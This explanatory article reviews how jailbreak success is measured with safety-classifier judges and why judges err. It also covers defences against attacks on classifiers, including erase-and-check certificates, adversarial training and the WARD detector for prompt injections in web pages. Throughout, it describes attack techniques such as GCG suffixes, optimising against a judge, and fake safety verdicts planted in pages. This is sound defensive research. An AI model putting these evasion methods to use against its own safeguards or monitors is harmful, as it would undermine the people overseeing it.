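Some experiments need no judge. SelfGrader's test, for example, measures the share of known harmful prompts that the classifier passed. But to find out whether an attack made the main model produce something harmful, someone has to read the replies. There may be many thousands of them, so researchers usually leave this to a judge, often an open safety classifier. An open judge costs nothing per reply and doesn't change without notice. Schwinn and colleagues (2026) also found, in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, that researchers who send harmful text to commercial models risk losing their accounts.

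The choice of judge can greatly change an attack's measured success rate. Suppose an attack draws 100 replies from the main model, of which 20 are harmful. A judge with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 2% would flag 18 harmful replies and one or two harmless ones, for a success rate of about 20%. Given the same replies, a judge with 95% recall and a false positive rate of 25% would flag 19 harmful ones and 20 harmless ones, for a success rate of 39%.

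Judges disagree in practice. *ShallowDefend* (2026) found only moderate correlation between the verdicts of several judges, even among judges of the same style. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), Llama Guard 3 was the main judge and counted 285 of 720 attempts as successes. The study used these verdicts to assign each combination of model and attack to a type, based on how the model's logits changed during generation. With GPT-4o as the judge, the type changed for 3 of the 11 combinations that could be compared. The choice of judge can therefore affect a study's explanation of an attack as well as its success rate. *The Great Pretender* (2026) examines how a judge whose output is sampled at random can give different verdicts on the same reply.

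An experiment can also become circular if researchers use Llama Guard in the same way to filter replies and to judge them. If the filter blocks every reply it considers unsafe, the measured attack success rate will be zero, because the judge will also miss every harmful reply that the filter missed.

Schwinn and colleagues tested four judges against human readers. They drew 100 harmful requests at random from HarmBench and put them to four open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, using five methods that ranged from asking many times to GCG. StrongREJECT, a separate automatic judge, screened all the replies, and people then rated 6,642 of those it flagged. They used a scale from 1, a clear refusal, to 5, full compliance, and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers checked 90 of the ratings from hired labellers and agreed with 95% of the verdicts.

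People rated 1,437 of StrongREJECT's flagged replies as harmful and 5,205 as harmless, so only about 22% of its flags were correct. (The paper swaps the two percentages.) This figure isn't StrongREJECT's precision in general, because some methods produced far more replies than others.

For the main comparison, the researchers selected 2,746 replies, half of them harmful, so that guessing would be right 50% of the time. The judges were Llama Guard 3, NVIDIA's Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier and JailJudge. The paper gives two figures for their average accuracy, 53% and 57%. Accuracy varied with the attack and the model that wrote the replies. When the researchers asked for harmful content directly, the HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of the replies from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from the largest Gemma model.

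A different threshold would not have helped much. The researchers calculated how often JailJudge scored a harmful reply higher than a harmless one. Random scoring would give 50%. On replies from Llama 3.1 8B, the figure for JailJudge ranged from 48% to 64%, depending on the attack.

The judges could still do better than a coin flip on ordinary replies. This test used only replies that StrongREJECT had already flagged, so at least one judge had misclassified every harmless one. A judge that classified 900 plain refusals correctly, but only 55 of 100 difficult replies, would have an overall accuracy of 95.5%. Easy cases like these may be one reason why earlier tests found close agreement between judges and people. But an attack's success rate depends on the replies that a judge flags, and the errors were concentrated among those.

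The human raters judged whether the main model had complied, even if the instructions it gave would not have worked. A safety classifier such as Llama Guard instead checks whether a reply breaks a policy. A reply might break the policy without giving the attacker what they asked for, or comply in a way that the policy permits, so some of the apparent errors may again come from differences in definition.

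### Optimising against the judge

An attack that makes many attempts gives the judge many chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of 100 harmless replies with a probability of

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

With 500 harmless replies, the probability that the judge wrongly flags at least one is over 99%. Researchers usually count an attack on a request as successful if the judge flags any reply, so an attack can appear to succeed on almost every request without producing a harmful reply.

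Schwinn and colleagues found this problem with Best-of-N, a method that varies a request at random and collects many replies. To correct for false positives, they multiplied each attack's reported success rate by the judge's precision. For example, a reported rate of 80% with a precision of 25% becomes 20%. In one comparison on the smallest Gemma model, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it.

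The correction can only lower a success rate, because people didn't read the replies that StrongREJECT had passed, so the study couldn't count the harmful ones among them. It can also lower the rate too much when the judge flags several replies to the same request. With a precision of 22%, a single flagged reply is probably harmless, but if the errors were independent, the probability that at least one of ten flagged replies was harmful would be 1 − 0.78¹⁰, or about 92%. Schwinn and colleagues therefore recommend collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first. However, a judge may make the same mistake about every reply to a request, so ten flags may be weaker evidence than this calculation suggests.

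The problem can be worse if the attack uses the judge's scores to decide what to try next, because the search then selects whatever raises the score, including the judge's mistakes. One of the five methods did this, and it produced JailJudge's lowest figure, 48%. People rated replies from the later stages of the attacks as no more harmful than those from the earlier stages, which suggests that much of the optimisation did not make the replies more harmful.

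In Wichers and colleagues' experiment, the gap between the guiding and independent classifiers' counts depended on what text the guiding classifier received. In the basic search, it counted more than twice as many successes as the independent one. When it received only the response during the search, it counted fewer, 24% against 42%. The search could no longer raise the score by putting something offensive in the prompt, so it had to change what the main model wrote.

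An independent judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. Schwinn and colleagues found requests on which their judges agreed almost unanimously but were wrong. They also checked the fourth judge's verdict on replies that the other three had misjudged. One judge that was right 59% of the time overall was right on only 30% of these. If its errors had been independent of the others', the figure would have stayed near 59%. A majority vote among such judges would repeat their shared errors.

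The researchers also looked for easier requests to judge. Keeping only the 41 on which the judges did best raised average accuracy, but only to 70%, and this selection may favour obvious kinds of harm. For attacks that draw subtler replies, researchers still need people to read a sample, including some replies the judge passed.

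## Erase-and-check and adversarial training as defences

A developer who expects attackers to search for a classifier's errors can change how the system uses the classifier or retrain it. Erase-and-check runs the unmodified classifier on many shortened versions of each prompt. Adversarial training, which Meta recommends to operators of Llama Guard 3 Vision, changes the classifier's weights.

### Checking shortened prompts

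*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal et al., 2023) introduced erase-and-check, a defence against attacks that add text to a harmful prompt, as GCG does. Its simplest form assumes the added text comes at the end. The system classifies the full prompt, then deletes up to *d* tokens one at a time from the end, classifying what remains after each deletion. It flags the prompt if the classifier flags any version.

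Suppose a harmful request has 10 tokens, the attacker adds 3 more, and *d* is 5. The system checks the 13-token prompt and then versions with 12, 11, 10, 9 and 8 tokens. The 10-token version is the original request without the attacker's text.

The same thing happens whenever the added text is no longer than *d* tokens. If P is the harmful prompt and α is the added text, the proof has three steps:

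1. The system receives P + α, where α has *k* tokens and *k* is at most *d*.
2. One of the versions it checks is P + α without the last *k* tokens, which is P.
3. If the classifier flags P on its own, it also flags this version, so the system flags P + α.

For any set of harmful prompts, it follows that

recall of erase-and-check on P + α ≥ recall of the classifier on P

Erase-and-check provides a certificate, a proven limit on what any attack of a certain kind can achieve. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ strings of 20 tokens, far too many to test, but the proof covers them all. The developer only has to measure the classifier's recall on ordinary harmful prompts. The certificate also holds against an attacker who has the weights and knows about the defence. If the classifier's answers are partly random, the same argument applies to the probability that it flags the harmful prompt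 P.

Kumar and colleagues tried the method with two classifiers. Llama 2, a general model they instructed to classify prompts, caught 92% of 520 harmful prompts from the AdvBench dataset. A DistilBERT encoder they trained for the task caught all 120 of its harmful test prompts. The certified detection rates under attack are the same.

Both classifiers are now old, but the proof applies to any classifier. PolyGuard-8B, for example, caught 90.4% of the harmful prompts in *TRACE*, so erase-and-check would be guaranteed to catch at least 90.4% of them when an attacker adds text within the limit. The guaranteed rate can't be higher than the classifier's detection rate without an attack.

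### The cost of the extra checks

The attacker may also put the added text in the middle of the prompt or scatter it. The system then has to try every deletion that could restore the original. If the attacker could have added up to 2 tokens anywhere in a 30-token prompt, the system checks the full prompt, 30 versions with one token missing and 435 with two missing, or 466 in all. The table gives the number of checks for a prompt of 30 tokens, including the attacker's. The last column shows how many harmless prompts the system would flag if each check had a false positive rate of 1% and the errors were independent.

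| Added text that the guarantee covers | Checks | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 tokens at the end | 21 | 19% |
| One block of up to 20 tokens anywhere | 411 | 98% |
| Up to 2 tokens anywhere | 466 | 99% |
| Up to 6 tokens anywhere | 768,212 | Nearly 100% |

The first figure in the last column is 1 − 0.99²¹, which assumes that errors on different versions are independent. This is unrealistic because the versions share most of their text. A classifier that correctly passes a 30-token prompt will usually pass the first 29 tokens too. If the errors always occurred together, the system would flag only 1% of harmless prompts, however many versions it checked.

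Shortening a prompt can also create new errors. If a user asks "how to kill a Python process", deleting the last two words leaves "how to kill a". The classifier may flag this fragment even though it would pass the full question, so the error rate for shortened versions can be well above 1%.

To address this problem, Kumar and colleagues included shortened harmless prompts, labelled "safe", in DistilBERT's training data. They left out shortened harmful prompts because a piece of a harmful request may be harmless. They also instructed Llama 2 to answer "not harmful" if a request was too short or incomplete. With up to 20 tokens deleted from the end, the system passed 97% of harmless prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT.

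However, ChatGPT wrote these harmless prompts, and they were easy to recognise as harmless. They included requests to describe the life of Marie Curie and to explain supply and demand. *SoK* (2026) tested erase-and-check on XSTest, which includes harmless prompts worded like harmful ones. Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.0% of the harmless prompts by itself and 46.8% with erase-and-check. An operator would therefore need to test the method on borderline prompts before relying on it.

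The time per prompt also grows quickly with the number of tokens covered. On one A100 graphics card, the DistilBERT version took 0.32 seconds to cover 2 tokens anywhere in the prompt, 4.59 seconds to cover 4 and 28.11 seconds to cover 6. The harmless prompts in the dataset averaged only about 14 tokens, and DistilBERT is roughly a hundredth the size of Llama Guard 3 8B.

### Attacks outside the guarantee

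The proof requires the original harmful prompt to be one of the shortened versions. If an attacker rewords the request, no deletion restores the original wording. In *SoK*, nine attacks against Llama 3.1 8B with erase-and-check had an average success rate of 21%, ranging from 0% for three of them to 46%. The theorem doesn't cover rewording or additions longer than *d*, so these results don't contradict it.

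*Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) examined attacks that work through the meaning of the whole prompt, such as a fictional frame around a request. Deleting as much as half of the prompt, 198 tokens on average, made no difference because the remaining text still set up the frame. In 15.7% of the records, every shortened version was still unsafe, and in this group the defence missed 32% of the jailbreaks that had worked. The failures occurred when no shortened version was a plain harmful prompt, a case the theorem does not cover.

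The guarantee also doesn't stop an attacker from making a harmless prompt look harmful. The altered photographs in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* have this purpose, although Kumar and colleagues, like Meta, thought the attack made little sense in practice. For text, erase-and-check can only make the problem worse, because it flags a prompt if the classifier flags either the full prompt or any shortened version. Any added string that makes the plain classifier flag a harmless question therefore still works, and other strings can work by getting only a shortened version flagged.

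Flagging a prompt only if the classifier flags a majority of its versions would reduce false alarms but weaken the guarantee. Kumar and colleagues proved that a majority vote with up to 20 deletions cannot certify more than 10 added tokens.

### Choosing deletions with the gradient

Kumar and colleagues also designed three faster variants that check fewer versions and have no guarantee. One of them, GradEC, uses the classifier's gradient to decide which tokens to delete.

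GradEC gives each token a number between 0 and 1, called its mask value, and multiplies the token's embedding by it. A value of 1 keeps the token and a value of 0 removes it. A backward pass computes how a small change in each mask value would affect the score for "harmful". GradEC adjusts the values to raise that score, rounds them to 0 or 1, and classifies the text that remains. If the classifier flags this text, GradEC flags the original prompt. Otherwise, GradEC repeats the process, up to 100 times in the experiment.

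An attacker uses the classifier's gradient to choose words that hide a harmful request, and GradEC uses the same gradient to find and remove them. A harmless prompt should contain no hidden request, but deleting certain words from it could still cause a false alarm.

The researchers tested the variants on harmful prompts with up to 20 added tokens, selected using GCG to fool DistilBERT. Without a defence, DistilBERT detected none of the harmful prompts with 20 added tokens.

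| Variant | How it chooses what to check | Attacked prompts detected | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| RandEC | Checks a random 30% of the shortened versions | More than 90% | Less than 0.03 s |
| GreedyEC | Tries each single deletion and keeps the one that most raises the "harmful" score, nine times | More than 94% | Less than 0.06 s |
| GradEC | Adjusts all the mask values with the gradient | 76% | Less than 0.4 s |

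The gradient-based method performed worst and took the longest. It probably performed poorly because deleting a token changes its mask value from 1 to 0, and a gradient is accurate only for small changes. GreedyEC measures the effect of each deletion by running the classifier, which takes little compute with a model as small as DistilBERT. With a classifier of several billion parameters, a backward pass that covers all the tokens at once could be more practical.

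When the added text has 20 tokens, a random 30% of the versions includes the original prompt only 30% of the time. RandEC still detected more than 90% of the attacks, so deleting only part of the added text was evidently often enough to break them.

GCG attacked DistilBERT alone and didn't account for GradEC's deletions. An attacker who knew about GradEC could look for text that fools the classifier and also steers the gradient towards deleting the wrong tokens. The 76% therefore doesn't measure resistance to an adaptive attack. Full erase-and-check doesn't need such a test for added text within its limit, because the proof covers every possible string.

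### Later certificates

Unlike erase-and-check's certificate, other certificates depend on how fragile the attack's added text is. SmoothLLM randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt and combines the results. Its guarantee assumes that an attack stops working once a certain number of characters in the added text have changed, as *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) explains. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) replaces this with a weaker assumption, that such changes stop the attack with at least a stated probability. A developer can estimate this probability from known attacks, but a new attack may be less fragile.

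*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extended certificates to attacks that change a picture and add text at the same time. The researchers tested the method on LLaVA-Guard, one of the open image classifiers in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*. The method makes 10,000 noisy copies of an input, with random changes to the pixels and to the tokens at the end of the text, and counts how many the classifier flags. The noisy copies of two similar inputs overlap, so the share flagged can't differ much between them, and the researchers can calculate how far an attacker could lower it.

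They used 400 pairs of a picture and a text that were harmless separately but unsafe together. On the 100 pairs for which at least one of the methods they compared gave a useful certificate, the combined method covered an average of 3.07 added tokens. With one added token, it also covered changes to the picture up to an average distance of 3.76, where distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. If every value in a 224-by-224 colour picture moved by 8/255, the distance would be

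√150,528 × 8/255 ≈ 12

If the researchers' pixel scale is similar, the certificate doesn't cover a full PGD attack at the usual limit. The average fell to 0.33 tokens when an attacker could change tokens anywhere in the text instead of only adding them at the end.

Computing the certificate took about 500 seconds per input on an H100 graphics card. The certificate also used a very low threshold, so the system flags an input if more than about one in 22,000 of its noisy copies looks unsafe. This makes it hard for an attacker to hide a harmful input, but the system would also flag a harmless input if the classifier misjudged even one in 10,000 of its noisy copies.

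Delattre and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack that used gradients to target the share of flagged copies directly. The attack didn't violate any of the certificates, which is a useful check on the calculations, though it involved only 20 examples.

### Training on the worst allowed change

Adversarial training tries to make the classifier itself harder to fool. Mądry and colleagues described it as a problem with two parts:

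minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The symbols θ, y and L mean the same as in the formula for PGD. x is a training input, δ is a change to it, and Δ is the set of changes the attacker may make, for example, changes of up to 8/255 to each pixel value.

Adversarial training uses an attack to look for the change to each input that gives the highest loss, then adjusts the model's weights to minimise that loss on average. Ordinary training minimises the loss on the unchanged inputs instead.

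The earlier classifier with three inputs shows the difference. Its weights were 2, −1 and 0.5, and it gave the input (1, 0.5, 1) log-odds of 1.5. An attacker who could move each number by 0.5 lowered this to −0.25, which raised the loss from 0.20 to 0.83. Now change the weights to 1.5, 0 and 0.5 and keep the bias at −0.5. The unchanged input still has log-odds of 1.5, but the worst allowed change now lowers them only to

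1.5 − 0.5 × (1.5 + 0 + 0.5) = 0.5

The system still flags the input, and the worst loss is 0.47. Ordinary training would give the two classifiers the same loss on this input, while adversarial training would give the second a lower loss. However, adversarial training can make a classifier less accurate on other inputs, which may happen here because the second classifier ignores one of the three numbers.

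For images, a developer can use PGD to approximate the inputs that maximise the classifier's loss. For text, a prompt has too many rewordings with the same meaning to search them all, so developers use an attacker that finds some difficult examples. The loss on these examples may be much lower than the worst possible loss, so training against a weak attacker can look successful while leaving many errors in place.

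*DARWIN* (Qi, Wu et al., 2026) trains a classifier this way, starting from Qwen3Guard. In each round, an automated attacker disguises both harmful and harmless prompts, stopping for each prompt at the first disguise that the current classifier misjudges. If none works, the last attempt goes into the training data. The loss gives equal weight to the disguised prompt and the original, which is included so that the classifier doesn't get worse at ordinary prompts. The disguised harmless prompts serve the same purpose as those in WildGuard's training set.

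The finished classifier had an average recall of 95.0% on nine sets of harmful prompts and let through nearly all the prompts in six sets of ordinary harmless ones. The attacker used only the outputs of the models it attacked, so these results don't show how the classifier would handle an attack that uses its gradients.

### WARD's training loop

*WARD* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, May 2026) uses adversarial training to protect web agents, which browse and click on websites for a user. The pages they visit can contain prompt injections, such as a comment on a shopping site that tells the agent to send the user's address to a stranger. The WARD model reads the user's task, the page's HTML code and a screenshot. It writes a short analysis, the attacker's goal and the location of the injected text, then labels the page malicious or benign. The two versions have 0.8 billion and 2 billion parameters.

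The researchers trained it in three stages:

1. WARD learned from 177,585 examples from 709 web addresses and 10 simulated platforms, such as email and social media. About half of the examples contained malicious instructions.
2. It then learned from 10,500 malicious pages that also contained text aimed at the classifier, such as a false statement that the page was safe. The researchers added 10,500 benign pages to limit false alarms.
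3. In the last stage, Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote new attacks and revised them after each failure, with up to five attempts per example. It received WARD's earlier verdicts and a record of what had worked on the same site.

In the third stage, a second copy of Gemini 3 Flash rejected attacks that were too weak to mislead an agent. Without this check, the attacker could have appeared to fool WARD with harmless text that WARD was right to label benign. The remaining attacks became training examples. WARD received a reward of 1 for the right label and location, 0.5 for the right label alone and 0 otherwise. The researchers ran this loop three times, each time attacking the updated classifier.

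### WARD's results

Cao and colleagues tested WARD on five sets of web pages. One was their own set of 3,000 pages from sites not used in training, and the other four came from earlier studies. The smaller model's recall was 99.6% on their own set and 100% on the others. Three of the five sets contain only malicious pages, so a classifier that flagged everything would also score 100% on them. But WARD flagged only about 0.9% of the benign pages in the 3,000-page set, and 0.26% of the steps that a GPT-4o-based agent took in 802 ordinary web tasks.

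On the researchers' own test set, Llama Guard 4 caught 23.2% of malicious pages, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b caught 40.7% and Llama Guard 3 Vision caught none. OpenAI and Meta did not build these models to find instructions planted in web pages, so much of the gap reflects a difference in purpose. WebAgentGuard-8B, which its developers designed for this task, is a fairer comparison and caught 85.2%. GPT-5.4-Mini, a general model, caught 96.6% but also flagged about 6% of benign pages.

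The researchers then added a fake verdict to each malicious page, in the output format of the classifier under test. This table gives recall averaged over the five sets:

| Classifier | No fake verdict | In the HTML | In the screenshot | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebAgentGuard-8B | 76.5% | 38.7% | 64.8% | 53.8% |
| WARD-0.8B after stage 1 | 99.4% | 62.2% | 89.1% | 65.8% |
| WARD-0.8B after stage 3 | 99.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

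After stage 1, WARD was almost perfect on ordinary attacks but missed more than a third of them when the HTML contained a fake verdict. The second stage removed this weakness. The finished model did slightly better with fake verdicts than without them, presumably because it had learned to treat them as a sign of an attack.

A fake verdict is the same on every page, so the researchers also tested attackers that adapt. With up to ten attempts per page, Gemini 3 Flash got past the smaller model on 28.75% of pages before the third stage and 5.62% afterwards. For the larger model, the rate fell from 21.88% to 3.12%. The sites were new, but the attacker was the same model that had written the training attacks.

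A separate test used a different attacker, GPT-5.1, and 1,700 text tasks such as summaries and questions about documents. Attacks succeeded in 3.2% of cases against the smaller WARD model, compared with 45.7% for DataSentinel and about 92% for PromptArmor and Meta's Prompt Guard, three existing defences against prompt injection. This is stronger evidence that WARD's training carries over to new attackers. But Cao and colleagues report false positive rates only for web pages. WARD had not been trained on the kinds of documents in this test, and flagging many harmless ones would also lower the attackers' success rate.

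In one of the difficult remaining cases, a user wanted the first ten used city bikes in Berlin for less than €200. The attacker added a "Smart Search" box to the marketplace's page with ten invented listings in the format the user had requested, and WARD labelled the page benign. The box contained no suspicious command and looked like a normal feature, so a stricter classifier would probably also flag many real recommendation boxes.

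### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

All of WARD's attackers were language models that wrote plausible text. Cao and colleagues did not test attacks that use gradients to change pixels, and they warn that WARD may not stop such attacks. They consider these attacks less practical because the attacker needs access to the agent's model or a similar one, needs control over how the page appears on screen, and must run a separate search for each page.

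An attack on WARD itself can easily meet the first condition because WARD's weights are public. Someone who uploads a product photograph also controls some of the pixels in the screenshot. WARD writes its analysis before the label, which interrupts the gradient, but altered photographs still fooled ShieldVLM, which also reasons first. A white-box test would have to include changes to both the text and the pixels.

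Fixed test sets can't replace such a test. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) compared ten open classifiers on 1,445 prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B correctly classified 91.0% of the prompts from public benchmarks but only 33.8% of the new ones. Young suggests that some benchmark prompts had been in the training data, although the new prompts may also have been harder.

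Even a strong attack is a poor test of a defence if it optimises for the wrong target. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) compared ordinary GCG with a white-box version also designed to lower the classifier's "harmful" score. Under ordinary GCG, Llama Guard 3 8B caught all the harmful prompts and Llama Guard 4 caught 91.7%. Under the white-box version, Llama Guard 3 caught 1 of 50, Llama Guard 4 caught none and WildGuard caught 11. The test of SelfGrader had a similar flaw, because the attack's search targeted one answer instead of the final score.

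The same study proposes a detector called LADE, which caught 24 of the 50 prompts under an adaptive attack aimed at it. Its developers attribute this to the source of its signal, which makes the signal harder to separate from the main model's answer. An attacker can fool a separate classifier with little effect on that answer. Adding successful evasions to LADE's examples still helped when the developers reran the attack on the new version, but they don't claim that this would stop a different kind of attack.

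Erase-and-check could protect Llama Guard 3 from this attack if the added text were no longer than the maximum length it is set to erase. The system would then catch at least as many of the 50 prompts as Llama Guard 3 catches without an attack, however long the attacker searched. Checking for up to 20 tokens added at the end would take up to 21 runs of an 8-billion-parameter model per prompt, and the guarantee would not cover reworded requests.
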